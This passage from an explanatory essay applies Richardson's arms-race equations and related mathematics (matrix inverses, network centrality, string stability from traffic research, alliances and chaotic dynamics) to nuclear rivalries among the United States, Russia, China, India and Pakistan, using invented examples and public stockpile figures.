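Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the exponent −1 marks the inverse, the matrix that undoes multiplication by I − B. The two expressions are equal because multiplying the long sum by I − B cancels every term except p. The number in row i and column j of the inverse is the amount of extra arms state i ends up with after a one-unit push at state j. Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, derives the same formula for people who put in more effort when others do. The formula is also Šiljak's resting point for many nations, −A⁻¹g, rewritten in terms of reaction ratios.

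Real states react continuously and at the same time. The rounds are only a way to calculate the result, but they give the same final levels.

The table below applies the formula to an illustrative chain of four states with two-way links. All the links have the same reaction ratio, and state 1 gets a push of 1.

| Reaction ratio | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
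| 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 4.4 | 25.0 |
| 0.61 | 11.5 | 17.3 | 16.8 | 10.2 | 55.9 |

At a ratio of 0.5, the buildup shrinks at every step away from state 1, where it started. At 0.6, state 2 ends with a larger buildup than state 1, even though each reaction is smaller than the buildup that provoked it. This happens because state 2 reacts to two neighbours and state 1 to only one.

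If each state's reaction ratios towards all its rivals sum to at most one, no state can end with a larger increase than the one that received the push. Any other state only reacts to its rivals, so if its ratios sum to less than one, its increase must be smaller than the largest of theirs. *Hadamard functions of inverse M-Matrices* contains the general result, and *Bounds on the Minimum Eigenvalue Modulus for Hadamard Products* (2026) extends it to a wider class of matrices. In the chain of four, the ratios of each middle state sum to 1.0 in the third row of the table and to 1.2 in the fourth.

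The formula is valid only for a stable system. At a ratio of 0.7 the chain is unstable, but the inverse still exists and implies that a push of 1 at state 1 leaves state 2 with 1.6 fewer units. This result is meaningless because the sum of the rounds is infinite.

### Why the response rises so steeply near the limit

Between the third and fourth rows of the table, the reaction ratio rises by a fifth and the total response rises sixfold. Raising the ratio by another 0.01 more than doubles the total response, which becomes infinite when the ratio reaches 0.618.

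The reason is how many rounds add noticeably to the total. After the first few rounds, each round is a fixed multiple of the one before. This multiple is the spectral radius of B, the size of its largest eigenvalue, and it is 0.81 when the ratio is 0.5 and 0.97 when the ratio is 0.6. Rounds that shrink by 19 per cent each time soon add little, while rounds that shrink by 3 per cent keep adding to the total for dozens of rounds. A series whose terms shrink by a constant factor r adds up to 1/(1 − r) times its first term, which is about 5 times for r = 0.81 and about 34 times for r = 0.97. If no link is negative, the system is stable exactly when the spectral radius is below one.

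Forecasts close to the limit are therefore of very little use. Nobody knows a reaction ratio to the nearest hundredth, and here a difference of one hundredth changes the total from 25 to 56. A system this close to the limit also takes decades to settle. With a fatigue coefficient of 1 per year, the chain with a ratio of 0.6 has added only 6.5 of its 25 units after ten years. Changes in governments, weapons and alliances would probably alter the coefficients long before the rest were added.

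### Which positions matter most

Sociologists used the same sum much earlier to measure how important a person is in a network when importance comes partly from being connected to important people. Their measure, Katz–Bonacich centrality, gives each member a starting value and adds everything that reaches it along paths of every length, with longer paths counting for less. *Introduction to Network Games with Linear Best Responses* (2018) cites a 1987 paper by Bonacich for this measure. The final arms levels in Richardson's model are centralities of this kind, with c as the starting values.

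As the spectral radius approaches one, long paths account for most of the response. Golub shows that the influence of the starting values then fades, and the response's proportions across the states come to depend only on the links. In the chain of four, these proportions are 1 : 1.6 : 1.6 : 1, and the last row of the table is already close to them.

Golub also defines a member's "keyness" as the amount by which a push at that member raises the total. At a ratio of 0.5, a push at either end of the chain raises total arms by 4 units, and a push at either middle state raises them by 6. At 0.6, the figures are 25 and 40. A treaty that could restrain only one state would therefore reduce total arms most by restraining one in the middle.

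When links run one way, the state that causes the most arming usually differs from the state that ends up with the most arms. In the one-way chain with ratios of 1.5, a push of 1 unit at state 1 raises the total by 8.1 units, while the same push at state 4 raises it by only 1. If all four states get that push, state 1 ends 1 unit higher and state 4 ends 8.1 units higher.

Southern Asia has both kinds of link. Suppose, for illustration, that India adds 0.5 units of arms for each unit China adds and 0.2 for each unit Pakistan adds, that Pakistan adds 0.8 for each unit India adds, and that China reacts to neither. One more unit in China then leads to 0.60 in India and 0.48 in Pakistan, for a total increase of 2.07. An independent one-unit increase by India raises the total by 2.14, and one by Pakistan raises it by 1.43. China's increase therefore raises the total almost as much as India's, even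 though China reacts to nobody and India stands between the other two. If India reacted slightly more strongly to China, China's increase would raise the total more than India's.

### Numbers and proportions

If a rival adds 100 warheads and a state responds by adding 20, the reaction ratio is 0.2 and the buildup has shrunk. But if that state had only 20 warheads before, its arsenal has doubled. The proportional ratio compares the two percentage increases. It equals the reaction ratio multiplied by the rival's arsenal and divided by the reacting state's own. When it exceeds one, the buildup grows in percentage terms.

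Nuclear arsenals are so unequal that the two measures often give different results. The Stockholm peace research institute's summary *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (SIPRI, 2026) puts China's arsenal at about 620 warheads. According to the same summary, 1,000 would be only about a quarter of the American or the Russian stockpile, which implies roughly 4,000 each. The Wire (2026) gives SIPRI's figures for India and Pakistan as 190 and 170 warheads.

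Suppose that the United States added 400 warheads, China answered with 62, India answered China with 19, and Pakistan answered India with 17. The number of warheads added shrinks at every link, with ratios of 0.16, 0.31 and 0.89, but each arsenal grows by a tenth. If a country responded at a higher ratio, its arsenal would grow by a larger percentage than its rival's, so the buildup would grow in proportional terms. The ratios come only from the sizes of the arsenals and are not estimates of how the four countries behave. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that world stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads during 2025, equal to about 3 per cent of the American stockpile and three quarters of Pakistan's.

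Measuring buildups as percentages of each rival's arsenal instead of in absolute amounts doesn't change whether the system is stable, because the sizes of the arsenals cancel around any closed circuit of rivals. In a stable pair, therefore, at most one rival can respond to a percentage increase in the other's arsenal with a larger percentage increase in its own.

In Richardson's equations, if no grievance term or link is negative and the system starts at rest, the state that receives the push always has the largest percentage increase. This is because each state's arms at rest are the sum of its reactions to its rivals and whatever it holds on its own account. Its proportional ratios therefore cannot sum to more than one, and the earlier rule applies. In the chain of four with a ratio of 0.6, the end states rest at 250 units and the middle ones at 400. A push of 1 at state 1 raises the four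 arsenals by 2.3, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7 per cent. State 2 adds more units than state 1 but grows by a smaller percentage.

A small arsenal can therefore double in response to a 10 per cent rise in a rival's arsenal only if something else initially keeps it small. One possibility is goodwill, represented by a negative grievance term. A state with a reaction ratio of 0.2 towards a rival with 1,000 warheads would hold 200 out of fear, but a strongly negative grievance term could reduce this to 20. If the rival then increases its arsenal to 1,100, the state increases its own to 40. A reaction that starts only above some threshold could have a similar effect.

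Whether numbers or proportions are the better measure depends on what the government fears. A government worried about how many of its missiles would survive a first strike has to count warheads. William Caspary, an early critic of Richardson, held that security depends on relative strength, and Šiljak built this into a second, more general model. In it, doubling every arsenal at once leaves every reaction unchanged. The arsenals then settle into fixed proportions, but not at any particular level.

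### Surges that fade

So far every push has been permanent, but a temporary one can also grow as it travels, even in a system that returns to where it began. For example, each state in a one-way chain might have a fatigue coefficient of 1 per year and a reaction ratio of 3. If state 1 suddenly acquires one extra unit and then lets it go, state 2 peaks at 1.1 extra units after one year, state 3 at 2.4 after two years, and state 4 at 6.0 after three. By then state 1 has shed 95 per cent of its surplus, so almost nothing remains of what caused state 4's buildup. All four states later return to their old levels.

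Ecologists study such surges in disturbed lakes, forests and animal populations. Michael Neubert and Hal Caswell introduced the term "reactivity" for the fastest rate at which a disturbance can initially grow. In *A Radial and Tangential Framework for Studying Transient Reactivity in Two-Dimensional Systems*, Broda, Haslam-Hyde and Zeeman (2025) measure a disturbance by its distance from the resting point, the square root of the sum of the squared deviations. They define reactivity as the largest eigenvalue of ½(A + Aᵀ), where Aᵀ is the matrix A with rows and columns exchanged. A system is reactive if this number is positive, which is possible even when every eigenvalue of A is negative.

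With the sign of one variable changed, their example describes an arms race between two states. The first has a fatigue coefficient of 1 and a defence coefficient of 8 towards the second, which has a fatigue coefficient of 3 and does not react to the first. The eigenvalues are −1 and −3, so the pair is stable. Yet the disturbance that grows most reaches about 1.67 times its original size before dying away. If the rates are yearly, it peaks after about half a year.

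One-way and unequal links make such surges possible. *Non-normality, reactivity, and intrinsic stochasticity in neural dynamics* (2018) points out that a stable matrix is never reactive if it is "normal", a class that includes every symmetric matrix. States with equal fatigue whose links are equally strong in both directions therefore show no surge in this measure, though their total arms may still rise for a while. For example, if one state faces four rivals that ignore one another, and every link has a ratio of 0.45, one extra unit of arms in the central state raises the total to about 1.28 units after a year, and then the total falls. The total rises at first whenever an extra unit provokes more arming in the other states than fatigue removes in the state that holds it.

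Nobody seems to have measured the reactivity of a real arms race, but there is some reason to expect arms races to be reactive. Neubert, Caswell and Solow (2008) report in *Reactivity and the transient responses of ecological systems to perturbations* that models ranging from nutrient cycles to predators and prey are highly reactive. *Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks* (2018) finds that strong non-normality, which is necessary for reactivity, is widespread in observed networks from many fields. Richardson's coefficients for 1935 are lopsided in this way, with Germany reacting strongly to states that hardly react to it.

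Surges can also accumulate over time. Broda and colleagues explain that a linear system with changing coefficients can grow without limit even if its coefficients at each moment would make it stable. For example, suppose two states have fatigue coefficients of 1 and react to each other in alternate years, each with a defence coefficient of 3 when it reacts and zero when it doesn't. The pair passes Richardson's test at every moment because one state is always ignoring the other, but their arms eventually grow by nearly half over each two-year cycle. Defence coefficients do change, as India's towards Pakistan apparently has, so checking stability at only one date can miss such a race.

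### Lines of cars

The closest developed theory of disturbances that grow along a line comes from traffic engineering. When the first car in a column brakes briefly, each car behind it may brake a little harder than the one ahead, until a car far back has to stop. Engineers call a column "string stable" if disturbances do not grow as they pass along it. No arms race study seems to have applied this idea.

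Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, distinguish string stability from plant stability, which means that the cars return to steady driving once outside disturbances end. They tested seven 2018 car models with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car in front. They recorded over 1,200 miles of driving, fitted a model to each car, and found all seven string unstable. They then drove seven identical cars behind a leader that slowed by 6 miles per hour. The disturbance had grown to 25 miles per hour by the last car, whose cruise control switched off. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, give 19 miles per hour for the same test. These figures imply average growth of 23 or 18 per cent per car, which would be hard to notice from inside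 any one car.

A textbook model in Korbmacher and colleagues shows how much stricter string stability is than stability for a single follower. Each car aims for a gap that takes T seconds to cover and needs about τ seconds to adjust its speed. A single car behind a leader at constant speed settles into a steady gap whenever T and τ are positive, but a long column is string stable only if T is at least twice τ.

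The engineers' method measures how strongly each follower passes on a disturbance that swings up and down at a given frequency ω (in radians per year). In a one-way chain of Richardson states, each follower multiplies the size of the swing by k/√(α² + ω²). This factor falls as the frequency rises, so it is largest for a permanent change, where ω is zero and the factor equals the reaction ratio k/α. The chain is therefore string stable if no reaction ratio exceeds one. With a fatigue coefficient α of 1 and a defence coefficient k of 1.5, a permanent buildup grows by half at each link, but a budget swing that repeats every four years shrinks by a fifth.

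*On Disturbance Propagation in Vehicular Platoons with Different Communication Ranges* (2022) notes that the various definitions of string stability all require the limit on a disturbance's effect to be independent of the column's length. Ordinary stability has no such requirement. In a chain of arming states with two-way links and ratios of 0.5, a push of 1 at every state raises the middle states by 6 units if there are four states, 30 if there are ten and 110 if there are twenty. Each of these chains is stable, but no single limit holds for chains of every length. Vegamoor, Darbha and Rajagopal (2019), in *A Review of Automatic Vehicle Following Systems*, describe a proof of a similar result for cars that watch both the car ahead and the car behind. When such cars try to keep a fixed distance, a unit disturbance on every car causes a largest spacing error that increases with the length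 of the column.

Unequal two-way links are worse. *Disturbance scaling in bidirectional vehicle platoons* (2016) examines columns in which cars respond more to one neighbour's position than to the other's. Its upper bound on the effect of a disturbance grows exponentially with the number of cars, even when the column is stable. A chain of arming states behaves similarly. If each state has a ratio of 1.2 towards the state before it and 0.2 towards the state after it, the chain is stable at any length because the product of the ratios, 0.24, is below one quarter. Yet in a long chain, each state's final increase is about twice that of the state before it, except near the far end. In a chain of ten, a push of 1 at the start raises the last state by 288 units.

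The comparison with traffic fails in several places. A car that follows another has to end up at the same speed, or the gap between them would keep changing. Vegamoor and colleagues therefore set the factor for a permanent change at exactly one for a car that responds only to the car ahead. All the amplification in traffic comes from overshooting on the way to the new speed. A Richardson state in a one-way chain need not match the final level of the state it responds to, and it never overshoots after a permanent change, so all its amplification is in the final level.

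This result may reflect the form of the equations more than the behaviour of states. Vegamoor and colleagues warn against modelling a car as if a command set its speed directly, because a column of such cars can appear string stable when real cars, which have inertia, are not. Richardson's equations have the same simple form, so his chain could not show the overshoot that might well occur when a state orders ships years before they arrive.

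Extra links also have opposite effects in columns of cars and in Richardson's model. A column that keeps fixed distances is string unstable when each car responds only to the one in front, but it can become string stable if the leader broadcasts its movements to every car. Each car can then respond to the leader directly instead of relying on the exaggerated reactions of the car in front. In Richardson's model, another positive link adds a source of fear, so it can only raise the final arms levels or leave them unchanged. Conversely, Šiljak proved that weakening links never raises any state's final level.

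Traffic research hints that variety may help stability, though the evidence on human drivers conflicts. In *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) report that a column of 25 human-driven cars absorbed disturbances that grew into stop-and-go waves in a simulated column under cruise control. They attribute this to drivers who vary their gaps with speed. But Korbmacher and colleagues cite an experiment in which a jam formed spontaneously among 22 human drivers on a circular track. In another experiment, with 21 cars on a ring, a single car that kept a long gap made the traffic noticeably smoother. One restrained state can likewise stabilise a one-way ring of rivals. If three states have reaction ratios of 1.2 and a fourth has a ratio of 0.5, the product is 0.86 and the ring is stable, whereas four ratios of 1.2 would start a runaway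 race.

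## Alliances, peacemakers and the wish to match two rivals at once

A third state can join one of two rivals or restrain them both, and until it chooses, each rival has to guess whose side it would take. Hunter (1980), in *Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race*, showed how much the arms race depends on that guess.

In Hunter's all-against-all model, each nation fears an alliance of the other two, and arms grow without limit. When two nations are allied against the third, arms rise only until the weaker side approaches parity, and then both sides disarm. Hunter also let one nation sign a secret treaty with each of the others. That nation starts to disarm at once, while the other two race until the weaker has caught up and then disarm as well. He concluded that a race between two nations would not escalate forever if neither feared that the other would ally with a third.

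Simple equations can reproduce all of these results. Let A, B and C hold x, y and z units of arms, and suppose that each state arms in proportion to the gap between the arms it fears and the arms it can count on. K is the strength of this reaction, and the fatigue coefficient α works as before. In the all-against-all case, A's equation is

dx/dt = K(y + z − x) − αx

and the other two have the same form. If A and B are allies, each of them reacts to z − x − y, while C reacts to x + y − z. If C has secret treaties with both, it fears nobody, and A and B watch only each other. The table is an illustration with K = 0.5, α = 0.1, no grievances, and starting levels of 10 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C.

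| Case | After 1 year (A, B, C) | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All against all | 11.1, 9.7, 9.1 | 49, 49, 49 | 364, 364, 364 |
| A and B allied against C | 6.2, 2.6, 6.4 | 3.6, 1.2, 4.9 | 2.2, 0.7, 2.9 |
| C has secret treaties with A and B | 7.9, 6.6, 3.6 | 4.9, 4.8, 2.4 | 2.9, 2.9, 1.5 |

In the second row, C increases its arms from 4 to 6.5 units in about seventeen months. By then it has almost caught up with the allies, and everyone starts to disarm. In the third row, B does the same on a smaller scale.

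Richardson had rejected equations in which a nation reacts to a gap because they never produce a runaway race between two nations, but they can produce one among three. In the all-against-all case, a surplus shared by all three grows at the rate K − α, so the race runs away whenever the reaction (K) is stronger than fatigue (α). This happens because each nation fears a union of the other two; the presence of a third state would not be enough. If A compared itself with B and with C separately, its reaction would be K(y − x) + K(z − x), so an equal surplus would leave no gap and fatigue would wear the surplus away.

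The calm that follows the secret treaties looks fragile because A and B both expect C's help, and at least one of them is wrong. If they found out, they would presumably return to the situation in the first row of the table.

### Three states cannot all match the other two

Suppose states A, B and C hold x, y and z arms respectively. If A insists on at least as many arms as B and C together, and B insists on at least as many as A and C together, then x ≥ y + z and y ≥ x + z. Adding the two gives x + y ≥ x + y + 2z, so both demands can be met only if C has no arms. If C makes the same demand, all three can be met only if no state has any arms. Before 1914, Britain could aim for a fleet as large as the next two navies combined only so long as neither of those two had the same aim.

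A state might want only a fraction r of its two rivals' combined arms, plus a fixed amount c. If three identical states all do this, and each closes the gap between what it has and what it wants at the rate α, then r is the reaction ratio, and the race is stable only if r is below one half, the threshold for a triangle. Each state's arms then settle at c/(1 − 2r). With c = 10, that is 50 units if r is 0.4, 100 if r is 0.45 and 500 if r is 0.49.

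When states want different fractions of their rivals' combined arms, the condition for stability is that the shares they want of all the arms in the system sum to less than one. A state that wants r times the others' total wants a share r/(1 + r), so parity with both rivals together means a share of one half, and r = 1/2 means one third. If S is the total, each state's arms at equilibrium are x = r(S − x) + c, which gives x = (rS + c)/(1 + r). Adding these up over all the states gives a positive total only if the same condition holds. For example, if one of three states wants half, the other two together must want less than half for the system to be stable.

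The rule holds for any number of states, and if the states are identical, the limit on r falls as their number grows. Martins (2021), in *Revisiting the Arms Race Richardson's Model*, concludes that no such system stays stable once it has enough members, and takes this as some support for Kenneth Waltz's view that a world of two great powers is the most stable. This conclusion assumes that states react to each new rival as strongly as they did to earlier ones. It may not hold if states react less to each rival when they have more of them.

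### Equal ceilings after New START

The question became practical in February 2026, when New START expired. The Quincy Institute's *Strategic Prudence and Extending New START* describes the treaty as the last nuclear arms control agreement between the United States and Russia. The next month, Amy Nelson and Michael O'Hanlon argued in Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* that equal ceilings will not work for three powers. In their view, the United States cannot accept limits that let Russia and China each match its forces, while Russia and China would refuse limits that kept their combined forces below those of the United States, Britain and France. They write that such a framework "lacks a stable resting point" with three actors whose relative strength is changing. They cite a Pentagon report that China could have 1,000 warheads by 2030.

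The arithmetic supports them if the ceilings are equal, since any common ceiling lets Russia and China together hold twice what the United States holds. But the demands they list are compatible if the ceilings can differ. In an invented example, the United States has 1,500 warheads, Britain and France have 500 between them, Russia has 1,200 and China has 800. Neither Russia nor China matches the United States, and together they equal the three Western powers. Such an arrangement would be politically difficult because Russia would have to accept fewer warheads than the United States, and Moscow and Beijing would have to divide a joint allowance and trust each other to keep to it.

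So the dispute, as Nelson and O'Hanlon describe it, resembles Hunter's two allies against a third more than his all-against-all race. It would become the impossible case if Russia and China each also wanted to match the other and the United States combined. Nelson and O'Hanlon give no sign of that, and they treat Russia and China as strategically aligned. Sisson, Parkin and Ruiz write in *After New START, How Many Nuclear Weapons is Enough?* that rising concern about collusion between China and Russia is shaping American policy, including the request for a military budget of $1.5 trillion for the 2027 fiscal year. A budget of that size has many other causes, so it is weak evidence of how much influence this concern has.

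Nelson and O'Hanlon would replace binding ceilings with transparency, through data exchanges, declarations of planned forces, and political benchmarks that discourage large expansions. In Richardson's terms, this approach tries to lower the defence coefficients, which worst-case planning inflates, and lets arms levels adjust as a result.

The arithmetic also changes if each state expects the third to help the victim of an attack. A is then safe from B if A and C together can match B. The three such conditions require only that no state hold more than half of all arms, so equal arsenals of any size meet them. The doctrine of the balance of power likewise expects states to side against whichever of them threatens to dominate. Philip Schrodt brought the doctrine and the many-nation equations together in *The Richardson N-Nation Model and the Balance of Power* (1978). Games of deterrence model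 whether states would choose to side that way, while Richardson's equations take the choice as given in the size and sign of the links.

### Why an alliance can calm a race

Richardson supposed that when two nations form an alliance, their defence coefficients towards each other fall to zero. Šiljak turned this into a theorem, which states that a stable race with no negative links stays stable if each link is multiplied by any number from zero to one, even a different number for each link. Weaker links only reduce the reactions that each nation provokes, so the weights that satisfied the matrix test before still satisfy it. The theorem covers full alliances, partial ones in which some mutual fear remains, and neutral countries, which drop out of the race.

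An alliance can have a large effect on arms levels. In an illustrative triangle with fatigue coefficients of 1, links of 0.4 and grievance terms of 10, each state settles at 50 units. If A and B become allies and stop reacting to each other, they settle at 20.6 units each. C settles at 26.5, even though its own coefficients have not changed, because its rivals now have fewer arms. An alliance can also stop a runaway race. With links of 0.6 the triangle is unstable, but removing the link between A and B leaves a stable chain of three.

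Šiljak acknowledged that C may react more strongly to both A and B after they ally, and that his theorem does not cover an increase in any link. He pointed out that the matrix test still shows how large an increase would make the race unstable. In the example with links of 0.4, this happens when C's coefficient towards each ally reaches 1.25. The benefit of the alliance disappears well before that. At 0.67, C is back to 50 units, and above 0.9 all three states hold more than they did before the alliance. Stability is therefore a weak test of whether an alliance has done any good.

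The theorem is also weaker in Šiljak's second model, where states care about relative strength. He had to assume that the arsenals still have equilibrium proportions after the alliance forms, and that the alliance leaves no group of states uninfluenced by the rest. He found no counterpart to the result that arms levels fall.

Saperstein (1992), in *Alliance Building versus Independent Action*, reached a similar conclusion with quite different mathematics. His non-linear model has three identical nations and advances in discrete time steps. When the nations build alliances, disturbances in their relations never upset the peace, but when they arm independently, disturbances can grow into chaos. He assumes that strong chaos in the model represents crisis and war in the world. Without this assumption, the result concerns only the predictability of arms levels.

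Hunter's warning about third-party alliances concerns those that each nation thinks might exist. These make a race explode in his models, while an alliance that does exist calms it. An open alliance lowers the two links between its members and may raise the outsider's, whereas a merely suspected one raises the outsider's links and lowers none. In the triangle with links of 0.4, this makes a rumoured alliance considerably more dangerous than a real one. Suppose C wrongly believes that A and B have a secret pact. Because A and B still fear each other, C's coefficient towards each of them can rise only to 0.75 before arms run away, compared with 1.25 if the pact were real. If all three suspect the others in the same way, the limit is 0.5.

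### Allies who rely on each other

A state may not only feel unthreatened by an ally's arms but also spend less on its own, because it can rely on forces the ally has paid for. Beckmann and colleagues represent this by making the links between allies negative. Richardson had not done this, and with negative links Šiljak's theorem no longer applies.

Moderate reliance on an ally lowers arms further. If A and B in the previous example each shed 0.3 units for every unit the other holds, they settle at 14.3 units and C at 21.4. But if each sheds more than one unit for every unit the other adds, the alliance becomes unstable. Any difference between the two allies then grows, and one keeps arming and the other keeps disarming until the second has no arms left.

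Beckmann and colleagues plot a case like this, with a fatigue coefficient of 0.05 for every party and links of 0.1 in size. The system is unstable, with growth rates of 0.05, 0.05 and −0.25, but it is not the unstable vortex they describe, in which arms would spiral outwards. Spiralling requires complex growth rates, which this system cannot have because its links are equally strong in both directions.

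### Peacemakers and cycles

A third party can also lead both rivals to arm less. Beckmann and colleagues call it an attenuator and suggest, with a cautious "hopefully", a NATO peacekeeping mission as an example. The attenuator is represented by its level of involvement rather than its arms. Its involvement rises when either rival arms, which in turn reduces both rivals' arming.

In their example, fatigue is again 0.05 and every link is 0.1 in size. Without the peacemaker, the two rivals' arms would grow without limit at a rate of 0.05. With it, their arms rise and fall in a cycle that takes about 47 units of time. The rivals arm, the peacemaker steps in, the rivals disarm, the peacemaker withdraws, and the rivals arm again.

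The steady cycle occurs only when each link is exactly twice the fatigue coefficient, a condition Beckmann and colleagues do not mention. The swings die away if fatigue is slightly higher and grow if it is slightly lower. No real system would keep that exact ratio for long, so a peacemaker of this kind should produce either fading or widening swings.

Positive links cannot produce lasting cycles, because the largest growth rate is always a real number and belongs to a pattern in which the states' arms move together. A one-way ring of rivals can have swings, but they always fade relative to this common movement, so the race either settles or climbs.

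A cycle needs a circuit of links that turns an increase into a decrease. With a peacemaker, a rise in A's arms increases the peacemaker's involvement, which then reduces A's arms. Two states can form such a circuit if one arms in response to the other and the other disarms in response, but their swings must fade because the real part of the growth rate is minus the average of their fatigue coefficients. With two rivals and a peacemaker, the rivals' mutual fear can offset the damping from fatigue, so the swings can persist.

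The table compares the arrangements, assuming that all fatigue coefficients are identical and all links are the same size. The reaction ratio here is the size of a link, ignoring its sign, divided by the fatigue coefficient.

| Arrangement | Ratio must stay below |
|---|---|
| Three mutual rivals | 0.50 |
| Two allies who ignore each other's arms, against a third state | 0.71 |
| Two allies who rely on each other's arms, against a third state | 1.00 |
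| Two rivals alone | 1.00 |
| Two rivals and a peacemaker | 2.00 |

The same third state can thus halve the limit for a pair or double it, depending on the signs of its links.

A peacemaker has to be strong enough to stop the race, though. Suppose the rivals have fatigue coefficients of 1 per year and links of 1.5, so that without a peacemaker their arms would grow at a rate of 0.5. If involvement rises by 0.4 for each unit a rival holds, and each rival cuts back by 0.4 for each unit of involvement, arms still grow without limit, at about half that rate. If both numbers are 0.6, arms settle to a steady level, oscillating with a period of about 16 years, and the oscillations halve in size about every three years.

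Once the rivals' ratio passes 2, making the peacemaker stronger does not help and only makes the growing swings faster. A peacemaker that adjusts more quickly raises this limit. If its fatigue coefficient is 2 instead of 1, it can calm rivals with a ratio of up to 3, provided its effect on them is strong enough. A peacemaker that adjusts slowly keeps acting after arms have fallen, which pushes the rivals too low, and then returns too late when they rearm.

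Even fading swings may be hard to observe. In a second example from Beckmann and colleagues, with unequal rivals, a full swing takes about 23 units of time, by which time the disturbance has shrunk to about a ten-thousandth of its original size. An observer would see arms return to normal, perhaps with one small overshoot.

Richardson's equations also give each state a single level of arms, or of hostility if the variable is a mood, so a state cannot be friendly towards one neighbour and hostile towards another. Beckmann and colleagues built a larger model in which each of three parties has a separate attitude towards each of the others and reacts to changes in how they treat it. They drew the coefficients at random, allowing negative ones, and in a typical run of 100 trials only 13 per cent settled into a steady state. Oscillations were frequent in both the stable and the unstable trials.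 States do not choose their friends at random, so the 13 per cent figure cannot be applied to real groups of three states.

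## Thresholds, budget ceilings, delays and misjudged strength

In Richardson's equations, a state responds immediately and proportionally to any increase in its rivals' arms. Real governments ignore small changes, run out of money, react late and misjudge what their rivals have. All four affect how a buildup spreads from state to state. The numerical examples below are invented unless a source is named.

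### Reactions that start above a threshold

Suppose four states form a one-way chain. Each ignores the first 10 units added by the state before it and answers every further unit with 1.5 of its own. If state 1 adds 20 units, state 2 adds 1.5 × (20 − 10) = 15, state 3 adds 7.5 and state 4 adds nothing. If state 1 adds 40, the others add 45, 52.5 and about 64. The chain therefore damps a buildup of less than 30 units and amplifies a larger one. If state 1 adds exactly 30, each of the others also adds 30.

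If the ratio above the threshold is 0.8 instead, every buildup ends after a few links. An increase of 100 units leads to successive increases of 72, 50, 32, 17 and 6 units, and the next state does not respond because 6 is below the threshold.

With two-way links, a threshold can make stability depend on the size of the disturbance. Suppose the earlier triplet, with fatigue coefficients of 1 and links of 0.6, has no grievances, and each state ignores the first 10 units that each rival holds. If all three hold 50 units, each loses 50 a year through fatigue and adds 1.2 × 40 = 48, so arms fall. If all three hold 70, each loses 70 and adds 72, so arms grow without limit. The tipping point is 60 units each. Any two of these states alone would disarm from any starting level. An analyst who estimated the coefficients in quiet years, when no state held more than 10 units, would find no reactions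 and judge the triplet safe.

### Budget ceilings

Without thresholds, and with grievance terms of 10, the same three states arm without limit. If none can afford more than 200 units, all three reach 200 after about eight years and stay there. Each would still add 50 units a year if it could, so this plateau is not a resting point in Richardson's sense. When economic growth raises the ceilings, arms rise too. Someone who saw only the flat budgets might well think the rivalry had ended.

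A ceiling on one rival can be enough to stop the race. If C has a limit of 50 units, A and B settle at 100 each even though they have no limits, because C stops reacting once it reaches its ceiling and A and B are stable as a pair. If C's limit is 200, they settle at 325 each.

A budget ceiling in one state also limits the buildup in the states after it. In a one-way chain where each state adds 1.5 times as much as the one before it, an increase of 40 units in state 1 leads to increases of 60, 90 and 135 in the others. If state 2 can afford only 50 more units, states 3 and 4 add 75 and 112.5, and they would add no more even if state 1 added 400. India would shield Pakistan from buildups earlier in the chain in this way if money, rather than India's view of what deterrence requires, determined the size of its forces.

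Patel (2025) builds the limit into the equations as a "carrying capacity", the greatest military strength a country can sustain, and applies the model to Russian and Ukrainian defence spending from 1994 to 2021. A fixed limit estimated in peacetime may not hold in war. Ukraine's spending rose many times over after the full-scale Russian invasion of 2022, and foreign governments paid part of the cost.

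### Chaotic races

Thresholds and ceilings change how strongly a state reacts to a rival's arms, but they never make it arm less as the rival grows stronger. If a state arms more as its rival grows stronger but then, past some point, arms less, the arms race can become chaotic. A chaotic system follows fixed rules, with no element of chance, but a tiny difference in starting levels grows until the two resulting histories no longer resemble each other.

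Masaki Tomochi and Mitsuo Kono published the best-known example in 1998. They kept Richardson's fatigue and grievance but made each nation's reaction depend on the difference between the two sides in weapons and military spending, according to a physics news item that Choate (1998) reposted. Physics World's *Chaos and the arms race* (1998) adds that, in the model, enmity promotes arming, deterrence suppresses it, and a large gap in armaments can push a state into irrational moves. Depending on the coefficients, arms settle at steady levels, repeat a cycle or vary chaotically. The race becomes chaotic when the two economies differ greatly and is more predictable when they are comparable.

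*Complex dynamics and control of arms race* (1997) seems to point the other way. In its discrete-time two-nation model, complicated behaviour occurs only if neither nation has an absolute advantage in both its level of arms and its ability to keep paying for them. The two findings may be compatible, since a poorer nation could be the better armed one. But they show that the conditions for chaos depend on which nonlinear reactions the modeller chooses, so neither reliably identifies which real pairs are unpredictable. Physics World mentions small, isolated countries such as Serbia as likely to take hazardous actions, but this example does not test the models.

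Chaos in continuous time requires at least three changing quantities or a delay. A two-nation model without a delay therefore has to track something besides each side's arms, such as spending, while a three-nation model already has three arms levels. But the mathematician Morris Hirsch proved in the 1980s that if more arms never lead any rival to arm less, and all the nations are linked directly or indirectly, nearly every bounded path approaches equilibrium. For chaos, then, some nation also has to respond to a rival's buildup by arming less, as deterrence leads it to do in Tomochi and Kono's model.

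### Two powers or three

Saperstein (1991), in *The “Long Peace”*, used chaos to ask whether the Cold War stayed cold because there were only two superpowers. His non-linear model starts with two powers and gradually adds a third by raising a coupling parameter from zero. As the third power's influence grows, competition stays predictable under a narrower range of conditions. He concluded that this supports the view that a three-power world is less stable than a two-power one.

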